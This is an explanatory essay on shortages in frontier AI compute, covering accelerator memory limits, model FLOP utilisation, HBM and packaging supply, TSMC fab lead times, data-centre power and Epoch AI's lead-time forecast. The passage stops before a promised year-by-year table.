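# Compute shortages in frontier AI, and whether the hardware and software ecosystem should mature before capacity expands

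## What compute is, and what makes something a bottleneck

Compute is the calculating power used to build and run artificial intelligence models. People use the word for both an amount of calculation and the hardware that performs it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Engineers measure the amount in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second. Nearly all of the calculation happens on accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia, the market leader, calls its accelerators GPUs, while Google makes TPUs and the Chinese company Huawei makes the Ascend line.

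The supply of compute has grown very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had compute equivalent to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, about 17 times as much as two years earlier. Developers still report that they have too little. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that a lack of compute had kept his company from training larger models, according to a leaked record that the news site Jiemian (界面新闻) published as *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). A complaint like his can mean too few chips or chips that run badly, and these problems have different remedies.

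### What an accelerator does

A neural network consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and running it mostly means multiplying grids of these numbers by grids of input data. Most steps in such a multiplication don't depend on one another, so a chip can do thousands of them at once. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia has devoted most of its new transistors to units that do only this kind of multiplication. In each of the H100's many processing blocks, these units complete 4,096 operations per clock cycle at 16-bit precision, while the general-purpose units beside them complete 256 at 32-bit precision. The whole chip peaks at about 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second.

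Few programs come near that peak, because the chip also has to move data. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, lists three limits: how fast the chip calculates, how fast data travels, and how much data the memory holds. Manufacturers ease the two data limits by mounting high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips, right beside the processor. A separate manufacturing step, advanced packaging, joins the processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) and the HBM stacks into one accelerator. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's version is called CoWoS.

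An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its HBM. Dividing peak speed by that figure shows that the chip must do roughly 300 operations for every byte it loads, or some of its arithmetic units will stand idle. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*, part of the documentation of an open-source compiler project, gives the rule:

attainable speed = min(operations per byte × memory bandwidth, peak speed)

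Engineers call a job compute-bound when peak speed limits it, and memory-bound when memory bandwidth does.

### Training and inference

Training runs a model over enormous amounts of data and adjusts its parameters after each batch. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. They put very different loads on the hardware, mainly because of how many tokens (words or fragments of words) a chip processes together in each.

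How To Scale Your Model shows that for a large multiplication in 16-bit numbers, the operations per byte roughly equal the number of tokens in the batch. A training run that spreads 512 passages of 4,096 tokens over 128 chips gives each chip about 16,000 tokens at a time, some fifty times what it needs to stay busy, so memory speed seldom limits training. The usual limits are arithmetic speed and, because a large model has to span many chips, the links between them. If two chips split one multiplication, each does half of the arithmetic but then has to send its partial sums to the other. With the textbook's figures for one Google chip (197 trillion FLOP per second, and a link that carries 45 billion bytes per second), the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic unless the matrices are more than 8,755 numbers wide. This is why companies build supernodes, or SuperPoDs, which connect hundreds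 or thousands of accelerators with links fast enough for them to work as one machine. Fortune (2025) quotes Huawei's Eric Xu calling his company's version "a single logical machine".

Inference has two phases. Ma and Patterson (2026) write in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the first phase, in which the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, is much like training and often compute-bound. In the second phase, the model produces the answer one token at a time. For a single request, the chip loads every parameter from memory for each token and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is about one operation per byte, and the H100 needs 300 to run at peak speed, so it can reach about a third of one per cent of that speed.

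Serving many requests together lets them share each load of the parameters, which greatly reduces the problem but does not remove it. Each request has its own growing record of earlier tokens, the key-value cache, and the chip must reread it for every new token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this part of the work as memory-bound at any batch size, and *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) concludes that most of a datacentre GPU's arithmetic units are idle while a model generates text. The mismatch between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has grown. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

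Many current models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. The parameters used for a token, called active parameters, determine most of the computation it requires, but the full set must be held in memory. Beam, a model by the American company Reflection AI, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At two bytes per parameter, the full set would take up about a terabyte of memory, though each token uses less than a twentieth of it.

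### Pretraining, post-training and experiments

Training happens in stages. Pretraining uses a large, broad set of data to produce a general-purpose "base model". For leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Post-training then refines the base model, for example through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developers' software rewards successful attempts.

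Beam's pretraining used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days. Its main reinforcement-learning campaign used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks. For every GPU that adjusted parameters, between 3.9 and 5.4 others ran the model to produce attempts. Most of the GPUs in this kind of post-training are therefore doing inference, so memory speed matters here as it does for other inference.

Developers also spend compute on research experiments, including smaller trial runs, synthetic data generation, and models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research and development (R&D) compute with what the final runs of their released models probably cost. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Their shares of FLOP would differ, because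 experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. If the 2024 proportions still held, the final runs of its released models used around a twentieth of its total compute.

### The binding constraint

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input whose shortage sets the output at a given moment, so that more of any other input adds nothing. Suppose a manufacturer has processor dies for 100 accelerators, HBM for 60 and packaging capacity for 80. Every accelerator needs all three, so the output is

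min(100, 60, 80) = 60

Another 50 dies would leave output at 60 accelerators and add to the manufacturer's spare dies. HBM for another 20 accelerators would raise output to 80. Beyond that, more HBM wouldn't help unless packaging capacity also grew.

Economists call this a Leontief production function, which assumes that one input cannot replace another. Chipmaking allows some substitution, since a designer can put less memory on each accelerator and accept slower inference. But spare silicon cannot replace missing memory, and the rule is a good first approximation wherever a product needs all its parts. Epoch AI estimates that memory and packaging were the scarce parts worldwide in 2025, and it names HBM as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. A single chip's attainable speed follows a rule of the same form, with bandwidth and arithmetic as the two inputs.

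### A formula for useful compute

A count of chips gives an idle accelerator the same weight as a busy one. What a developer actually gets is

useful compute = number of chips × peak speed × MFU × share of time running × time

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into useful model calculation. Engineers measure it by estimating how many FLOP the model needs per token, multiplying by the tokens it processes per second, and dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token for inference and 6 for training, plus a term for attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. The 2 FLOP are one multiplication and one addition. Training needs about 4 more to work out how each parameter should change.

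The share of time running is the fraction of calendar time when a run makes progress that it keeps. The rest is lost to crashes, restarts and work done since the last saved copy that has to be repeated. Reflection AI calls this share goodput, and its report gives a value for every term.

| Term | Beam's pretraining | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 6,144 | Making or buying more |
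| Peak speed of each | 2,250 trillion FLOP per second | Newer chip designs |
| MFU | 18% | Better routines, compilers and networking |
| Share of time running | 77% | Fewer faults, faster recovery |
| Time | 21.9 days | Patience |

The product is about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. As a check, 6 × 23.8 trillion training tokens × 23.4 billion active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within a tenth of that figure. The same chips running at full speed for the whole period would have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Reflection AI got about 14% of the theoretical amount.

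That is low but not extraordinary. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of Nvidia's own clusters, training MFU averaged about 20%, against the 35 to 50% they describe as healthy. They also found one job whose software reported 54% while counters on the chips showed 26%, because the program had miscounted the FLOP in an unusual model design.

The usual unit for comparing fleets, the H100-equivalent, leaves out MFU. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. This covers only the first two terms of the formula. Two fleets with the same H100-equivalent total can differ twofold in the compute they deliver, so MFU on Huawei's chips matters as much as the number Huawei ships.

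Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result. Capacity expansion means making, buying or installing more accelerators, along with the plants and data centres they need, and it raises the number of chips. Ecosystem maturity is how far the software, tools, suppliers and trained engineers around a chip let ordinary teams use it reliably and near its peak. Greater maturity raises MFU and the share of time running. Beam gives an example of how gains from maturity compare with adding chips. For the last fifth of pretraining, Reflection AI relaunched the job with fixes to its alerts, its schedule for saving progress and its detection of faulty hardware, and the share of time running rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. That is 26% more training from the same machines, about as much as 1,600 extra GPUs would have added. Swapping one small software routine for a faster one also cut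 the time per training step by 10%.

Raising MFU or running time differs from adding chips in both cost and potential gain. MFU and running time have ceilings. A run that already makes progress 77% of the time can gain at most 30% from perfect reliability, and How To Scale Your Model estimates that an H100 can usually reach 80 to 85% of its advertised peak. The number of chips has no such ceiling, but each additional chip requires money, electricity and a place in a factory's queue, and larger clusters have more data to exchange, which can lower MFU. Software takes engineers' time, but once it works it runs on every chip of the same type at almost no further cost, so a fix is worth more when the installed base (the number of that chip already in use) is larger.

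### Two meanings of "ecosystem"

A chip's ecosystem includes its programming tools, its libraries of ready-made routines, and the engineers who know them. CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform, and developers wrote most AI software for it first. CANN is Huawei's platform for Ascend, with its own compiler, runtime and communication library, and *Ascend to Science* (2026) compares its role to that of Nvidia's CUDA Toolkit. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI accelerators, warns that missing operations and immature tools can hide what a chip is able to do. Chu (2026) reported in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that DeepSeek published its inference software for Ascend in December 2026 so that other teams could build on its adaptation work.

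The other part is supply, meaning the firms that provide memory, packaging, manufacturing equipment and repair. Better software gets more out of existing chips, while better supply mostly means more chips, though quick repairs also keep existing chips running more of the time. So arguing that suppliers should mature first is close to arguing for more capacity, unlike arguing that software should mature first.

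Liang's remarks to investors touch on both parts. *DeepSeek投資者交流會內容曝光 梁文鋒直指Nvidia護城河快速瓦解*, 張's account of the meeting for the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports that DeepSeek had obtained 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 cards to get the ecosystem working, and that Liang saw production capacity as the only remaining problem. This plan raises the question of whether a chip's ecosystem should mature before companies make and buy the chip in large numbers, or whether it matures only once large numbers are in use.

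## The parts of an AI chip that run short

An accelerator needs processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, and the scarcest of the three has changed about once a year since 2024. In Epoch AI's model of production, the dies are made about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged about eight weeks before it ships. The designer must already have the memory by the time packaging starts.

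### Processor dies

A chip plant, or fab, prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers and cuts each wafer into dies. Manufacturers sort their processes into generations, or nodes, with names such as 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre. A smaller number means a newer process with denser and more efficient circuits, though the number no longer corresponds to any length on the chip.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced-node manufacturing. Its only rivals at those nodes are Samsung and Intel, and all three depend on one company, ASML of the Netherlands, for the machines that print the finest circuits. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored each layer of the supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Leading-edge lithography, the printing step, scored 10,000, which is the score of a monopoly.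 American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

TSMC's output rises slowly because it can't install new machines until a fab has a finished cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chips are made. C.C. Wei, the company's chief executive, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to ramp up. In the meantime, TSMC can only get more out of its existing fabs, so it is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work and moving some steps to fabs with spare capacity. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, expected these measures to push the 3-nanometre lines past 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026.

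### High-bandwidth memory

Ordinary computer memory, or DRAM, comes as flat chips on a circuit board, while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks DRAM dies, usually eight or twelve, on top of a base die that handles communication with the processor. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The market's score on Akimitsu's concentration index is 4,174, about the same as a market of 2.4 equal-sized firms. SK hynix has almost half the market, according to figures from the bank Nomura cited in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026).

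These companies make HBM from the same kind of wafers as ordinary DRAM, but HBM takes about three times as many wafers per gigabyte. Part of the reason is that an HBM die has thousands of vertical connections running through the silicon and a far wider interface than an ordinary die, and both take up space that could have held storage cells.

The rest is waste, because a stack works only if all its layers work. If each layer had a 98% chance of surviving the stacking process, a 12-layer stack would come out whole about 78% of the time (0.98¹²), and a failed stack usually means discarding eleven good dies along with the bad one. Customers also want faster memory, and more stacks fail at higher speeds. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia wanted HBM4, the generation that entered volume production in 2026, to run at about 11 gigabits per second per connection, and that manufacturers struggled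 to reach that speed at acceptable yields. They expected the three-to-one ratio to approach four to one with HBM4 and to rise again with its successor.

Each additional gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) removes three or more gigabytes of ordinary memory from the market, unless the manufacturer has new cleanroom space. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 7% of the world's DRAM, or nearly 80% of 2026 demand for HBM. But if each gigabyte of HBM displaces three gigabytes of DRAM, the wafers used for that DRAM would make only enough HBM to meet about a quarter of that demand.

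Manufacturers also no longer have a financial incentive to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. HBM used to earn much better margins, but by March 2026 the shortage of ordinary DRAM had raised its margins to about the level of HBM contracts or above. Accelerator designers would probably have to pay more to get extra HBM.

### Advanced packaging

TSMC's CoWoS process places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC does close to 90% of this packaging, which therefore scores 8,100 (90 squared) on Akimitsu's index.

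Packaging capacity has grown much faster than fab capacity. According to trade estimates that Epoch AI used, CoWoS capacity rose roughly fivefold in two years, from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. Packaging equipment is cheaper than fab equipment because the wiring is much coarser than a processor's. TSMC planned to spend 10 to 20% of its 2026 capital budget on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined, and 70 to 80% on advanced processes.

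Designers can also have outside firms such as ASE and Amkor do part of the work, or use Intel's rival method, EMIB, which Google and Amazon have begun to adopt for some of their chips. But accelerators keep getting bigger, which cancels part of the gain. The largest packages TSMC now makes in volume cover five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and versions at nine and fourteen times are in development, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), which includes a transcript of TSMC's October call. Fewer packages of that size fit on a wafer, so the number of accelerators grows more slowly than the number of wafers per month.

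### How the bottleneck moved

Packaging was the first part to run short. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC expanded, the four companies' share fell to between 80 and 85%, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became harder to get than packaging. Newer accelerators use far more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the pre-Blackwell H200. The four companies' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

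Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the same four designers used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. It calculated these shares from separate estimates of supply and demand.

On the supply side, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from its 3- to 5-nanometre processes by estimated wafer prices, then scaled the result up to include other manufacturers, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. It measured HBM in dollars and used Micron's published figures for the size of the market to arrive at $31.6 billion. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI interpolated between the year-end trade estimates to get 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. It also shifted the period for each input back by the number of weeks between that production step and shipment.

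On the demand side, it inferred the number of chips each company sold from revenue and average prices, and added the stock Nvidia and AMD had built up. It then converted chips into wafers and memory using die sizes, yields and the amount of HBM on each chip model. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, it repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, and reported the median.

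Measuring HBM in dollars probably overstates the four companies' share of the physical supply, because they buy the newest and most expensive kind. Leaving out Google's and Amazon's unfinished chips understates it. Neither error is plausibly large enough to explain the gap between 12% and 90%.

Suppliers had sold all the packaging and memory they could make, which is better evidence of a shortage than the gap in shares. Epoch AI reads the gap as a sign that packaging and memory were the bottlenecks, but AI designers would take a very high share even in a glut, because manufacturers make CoWoS packages and HBM almost entirely for AI chips. The shares do show what designers can do about a shortage. If the four companies doubled their use of advanced wafers, other customers would lose about 14% of theirs (12 out of 88), and a designer with enough money could do this by outbidding phone and PC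 makers. If the four bought all the packaging that other customers use, their output would rise by only about a ninth (10 out of 90), and they would then have to wait for TSMC to build more capacity.

### The 3-nanometre shortage as a test

In 2026, processor dies became one of the main limits, although by this reasoning they should never be a hard limit because wafers can always be diverted from phone chips.

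The 12% figure covers 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre production together, and in 2025 most accelerators came from the older part of that range. In 2026 the main accelerator families, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, all moved to 3 nanometres at nearly the same time. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures count the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers as well as accelerators, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, but AI's share of advanced chip production is clearly rising.

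AI companies got wafers at the expense of other customers. Chiam and colleagues describe AI customers as receiving "clear priority" over consumer electronics, though TSMC told investors that it doesn't favour some customers over others. TSMC's revenue fits Chiam and colleagues' account better. In the last quarter of 2025, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in about $18.5 billion and smartphones about $10.8 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, computing had risen to about $31.8 billion and smartphones had fallen to about $9.8 billion. Seasonal phone launches and price rises affect the comparison, but they probably don't explain a shift this large on their own.

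The memory shortage helped to free some of those wafers, because more expensive memory raises phone prices and reduces demand for phone processors. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if TSMC moved 5% of its 2026 smartphone wafers at 3 nanometres to accelerators, it could make about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs. Moving 25% would allow about 700,000 more, provided that Nvidia could also find the memory and packaging for them.

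The prediction held at first, but then there was little 3-nanometre capacity left for AI to take. With AI at 86% of 3-nanometre wafers, taking the rest would raise AI output by only about a sixth. Packaging was in a similar position in 2025. Phone makers are moving to the newer 2-nanometre process, which will leave more 3-nanometre capacity for AI, but TSMC has to build the 2-nanometre lines first.

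Packaging also ran short again. In March, Chiam and colleagues described it as tight but easing, and said TSMC had a reason not to build much more capacity, since extra packaging is useless without dies to package. By July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told investors that packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed competitors who could take some of the work. When a manufacturer sizes its packaging lines to match its expected wafer output, both run close to their limits, and small forecasting errors determine which one runs short.

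### What suppliers had sold by late 2026

SK hynix said on its October call that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). That includes orders still under discussion as well as signed contracts. In its results statement, SK hynix (2026) said its signed long-term agreements, with 14 customers, cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. It expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Micron and Samsung had sold most of their 2026 HBM by the spring, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*.

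TSMC doesn't publish an equivalent figure, but Wei said in October that the gap between AI demand and supply was still large, as 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026) reported. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* relays a report that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more production in early 2026.

The companies' October statements give these dates for new capacity:

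| Plant | What it makes | When |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | HBM4 | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK hynix Yongin, first phase | Memory | Full-scale operation in 2027 |
| TSMC Tainan, new fab | 3-nanometre wafers | First half of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3-nanometre wafers | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Tainan, additional fab | 3-nanometre wafers | First half of 2028 |
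| TSMC Japan, second fab | 3-nanometre wafers | 2028 |

TSMC also expects to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. Its fab dates are for the start of volume production, and by Wei's timetable a new fab needs another year or two to ramp up, so most of the extra 3-nanometre supply will come in 2028 or later. TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a process once it had reached its target, but it is departing from that practice with the four 3-nanometre fabs.

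Suppliers have an interest in telling investors that they have sold everything, and customers who fear a shortage tend to order more than they need. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK hynix's customers ask for more than twice what it can supply, but nobody can tell how much they would still buy if the memory were available. The compromises buyers make to get more memory are better evidence. SK hynix said that some customers were moving from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks so that the same number of memory dies would fill more stacks and complete more accelerators. One of them is rumoured to be Nvidia, according to 董. A designer short of processor dies or packaging would gain nothing from extra stacks, so memory was probably the binding constraint for at least one large buyer. Eight-layer stacks are also easier to make, which could be part of the reason for the switch.

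### Why suppliers build cautiously

Since 2024 the five largest cloud companies have tripled their combined capital spending, to more than $750 billion in 2026. According to Hindustan Times, the 50 or so largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers and other data-centre hardware raised theirs by only half over the same period. TSMC has raised its spending faster than most of them, from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) gives its 2026 budget as $60 billion to $64 billion. That budget is still only about a third of its sales, compared with around half in 2022.

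TSMC is cautious largely because its spending takes years to raise output. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told investors that the year's budget would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. Most of the increase would come in 2028 and 2029, so TSMC has to invest based on demand two or three years away. Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether that demand was real, and that a careless investment would be a disaster for the company. He had spent months questioning cloud companies about their returns and checking their finances.

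He also discounts what customers tell him. On the July call he said he believed each of them gave him honest numbers, but that the total was "not a truth". Each customer plans to win market share, and they can't all succeed.

I think TSMC and its customers disagree mainly because they bear the losses from different mistakes. AI developers go without chips if TSMC builds too little, while TSMC pays for the idle fabs if it builds too much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has urged TSMC to "just build more capacity", though OpenAI wouldn't bear the loss if the new fabs sat idle.

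Scarcity is also profitable for suppliers. On the January call, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, named full production lines as a main source of the company's high margins and credited them partly to disciplined capacity planning. SK hynix earned an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 47% a year earlier. This doesn't prove that the companies hold back supply on purpose, and both are building quickly. But a year's delay in adding capacity would cost them little, and far less than building a year too early could.

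Memory makers have found ways to expand without taking on all the risk. SK hynix is bringing forward the construction of its new buildings, but it will open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand appears, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. This finishes the slowest step early and leaves the decision on equipment until later. Its long-term contracts typically run for five years and include deposits and an agreed price range, so customers carry part of the risk. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and lithography machines themselves, according to Epoch AI.

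However, SK hynix's managers warned on the October call that building more fabs would not raise memory supply proportionally, because HBM takes more processing and because moving to finer circuits now adds less capacity per wafer than it used to.

TSMC also worries that customers might buy its chips without having the data centres or power to run them. In January the cloud companies told Wei that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that they had arranged their electricity years before. By October TSMC was sending its own staff to check construction and power supply at data centres in the United States, and Wei said the results so far were good.

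## Power, buildings, finance and lead times

An accelerator can't be used until it is installed in a building with enough electricity to run it. These buildings usually take longer to prepare than the chips take to make, and their funders must commit money before knowing how much the compute will earn.

### From a finished chip to a running one

The choice of site for a large data centre depends mostly on where enough electricity is available. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus, the cluster xAI built to train its Grok 3 model, needs about 300 megawatts. The next generation of clusters could each hold over a million GPUs and would need more than a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

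A developer can ask the local utility for a grid connection. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load and then builds what is missing, which can take years. The developer can also generate power on site, often with gas turbines, which avoids the wait for the grid but requires permits, fuel and turbines that other builders also want. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

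Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Older data centres remove it by blowing cold air through the racks, but the newest accelerators are packed so closely that builders pipe liquid to them instead. A hall designed for air cooling may need refitting before it can take them. The chips also need switches, cables and optical parts to exchange data. Coherent, which makes optical parts, has nearly sold out for 2027 and is taking orders for 2028 (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). Even ordinary processors (CPUs) can delay an installation. Hindustan Times reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need one CPU for every GPU, while chatbots need one for every twelve GPUs.

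The last step is commissioning, in which engineers switch the halls on in stages, test the power and cooling under load, and run trial jobs to find bad chips and cables before a training run depends on them. Large sites open building by building, so part of a campus can operate while the rest is under construction.

According to Epoch AI, a data centre costing several billion dollars typically takes one to two years to build, but projects vary a lot. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days. Crusoe planned to bring its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began. Meta's Hyperion site, at over 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years.

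Local opposition, regulation and energy costs can also delay data centres. Local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025, by one count cited in Hindustan Times. Maine's legislators voted in April 2026 to ban new sites above 20 megawatts until late 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. OpenAI paused its British data-centre project that month because of energy costs and regulation, according to the news site The Decoder.

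### How one shortage hides another

A company can run only as many chips as it both has and can power. Suppose a cloud company has powered space for 250,000 accelerators and receives 200,000. It runs them all and correctly reports that it is limited by its supply of chips. The next year it receives another 200,000 but adds powered space for only 50,000, so it cannot run 100,000 of its accelerators. Construction had fallen behind long before this, but nobody noticed while there was spare space.

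A power shortage can hide a chip shortage. A company without powered data center space postpones its chip deliveries, so the chipmaker's queue shortens and its managers underestimate demand. If they then delay building a new fab, there will be too few chips when the electricity arrives.

Evidence from 2026 points to shortages of both finished data centres and chips. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* cites reports that developers had delayed or cancelled roughly half the data centres due to open in the United States, with electrical components in short supply. Ivan Chiam of the research firm SemiAnalysis told Hindustan Times that there were not enough chips to fill the data centres then being built. Operators would have needed even more chips if the delayed buildings had opened on time, so the delays made the chip shortage look smaller than it was.

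Rental prices can't show which input is scarce. The cost of renting an H100 rose by around 30% between November 2025 and the spring of 2026, but that price covers the chip, building, electricity and network, so a shortage of any of them would raise it. Idle halls and chips are a better guide. Powered halls without chips indicate a chip shortage, while chips in storage indicate a shortage of power or buildings. Chiam's observation is evidence of this kind, and it agrees with what cloud companies told TSMC in January. Chips were therefore probably the main limit overall in early 2026, although power was the limit at many sites.

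Sam Altman said that memory, server assembly, data-centre capacity and "some random component" had each held OpenAI back at different times, according to Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026).

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects power to matter less than chips for the rest of the decade. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he argued that scaling power in the United States would not be a problem and that ASML would be the top constraint by 2030. This is plausible because power can come from turbines, engines, fuel cells or the grid, and many firms sell each of them, whereas ASML has no rival. But ample national supply does little to help a site that must wait three years for its own power connection.

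### Epoch AI's lead-time argument

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in developers' compute would soon slow because each larger step of spending depends on something that takes longer to build. It uses "lead time" for the period between planning a new AI model and deploying it. These are its estimates, with investment in inflation-adjusted dollars:

| Main constraint | A developer's compute investment | Lead time (years) |
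|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Constructing a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Very large data centre, or a power plant for one | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Major upgrade of an existing fab | About $30 billion | 2 |
| New leading-edge fab | About $300 billion | 4–5 |

Cloud companies will rent out hundreds or a few thousand GPUs at a few days' notice, which is enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Buying tens of thousands takes tens of weeks. A fab upgrade takes longer because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver a machine, and the fab then has to install it and raise its yield. A developer investing $300 billion might want tens or hundreds of millions of GPUs. Fab upgrades would not be enough to meet that demand, since TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024. From the top of the table to the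 bottom, investment grows about ten-thousandfold and lead time by four to five years, or about one year for each tenfold increase in investment.

Long lead times don't slow growth by themselves, because an investor with enough money and confidence could order everything today and have a thousand times the compute in five years. But since the costs are enormous and the returns uncertain, Epoch AI expects investors to scale up about tenfold at a time. They would deploy the products of each step and see what they earn before paying for the next, so longer lead times would mean a longer wait between decisions. As evidence of this caution, Epoch AI cites Altman's attempt to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, which investors and chip manufacturers met with disbelief.

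OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to push that date to about 2035.

A simple calculation reproduces the five-year delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, which takes 5.3 years at 2.2-fold a year. It is also 1.8 tenfold steps, so by the end, growth that used to take one year takes 2.8. Averaged over the whole period, the extra is about 0.9 years for each of the 5.3 years:

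5.3 + (1.8 ÷ 2) × 5.3 ≈ 10 years

The result depends heavily on the one-year figure. Epoch AI concedes that lead times might increase by as little as four months per tenfold step, in which case the same calculation gives about 2032. It also lists ways the argument could fail. Better benchmarks might let investors judge returns without waiting for deployment, developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay to shorten the schedule.

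The bottom row of the table has another weakness. TSMC starts new fabs on the basis of its customers' combined demand, so no single developer has to reach $300 billion before construction begins. By the time one does, some of the fabs it needs may already be running. However, as Epoch AI notes, a developer also has to share TSMC's output with its rivals.

### The forecast against the growth of 2026

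The table uses the same calculation to show what Epoch AI's rule predicts year by year. It starts from OpenAI's compute spending in mid-2025, about $13 billion a year, up from $6 billion a year in mid-2024. Each figure is the annual rate of spending at the middle of that year.

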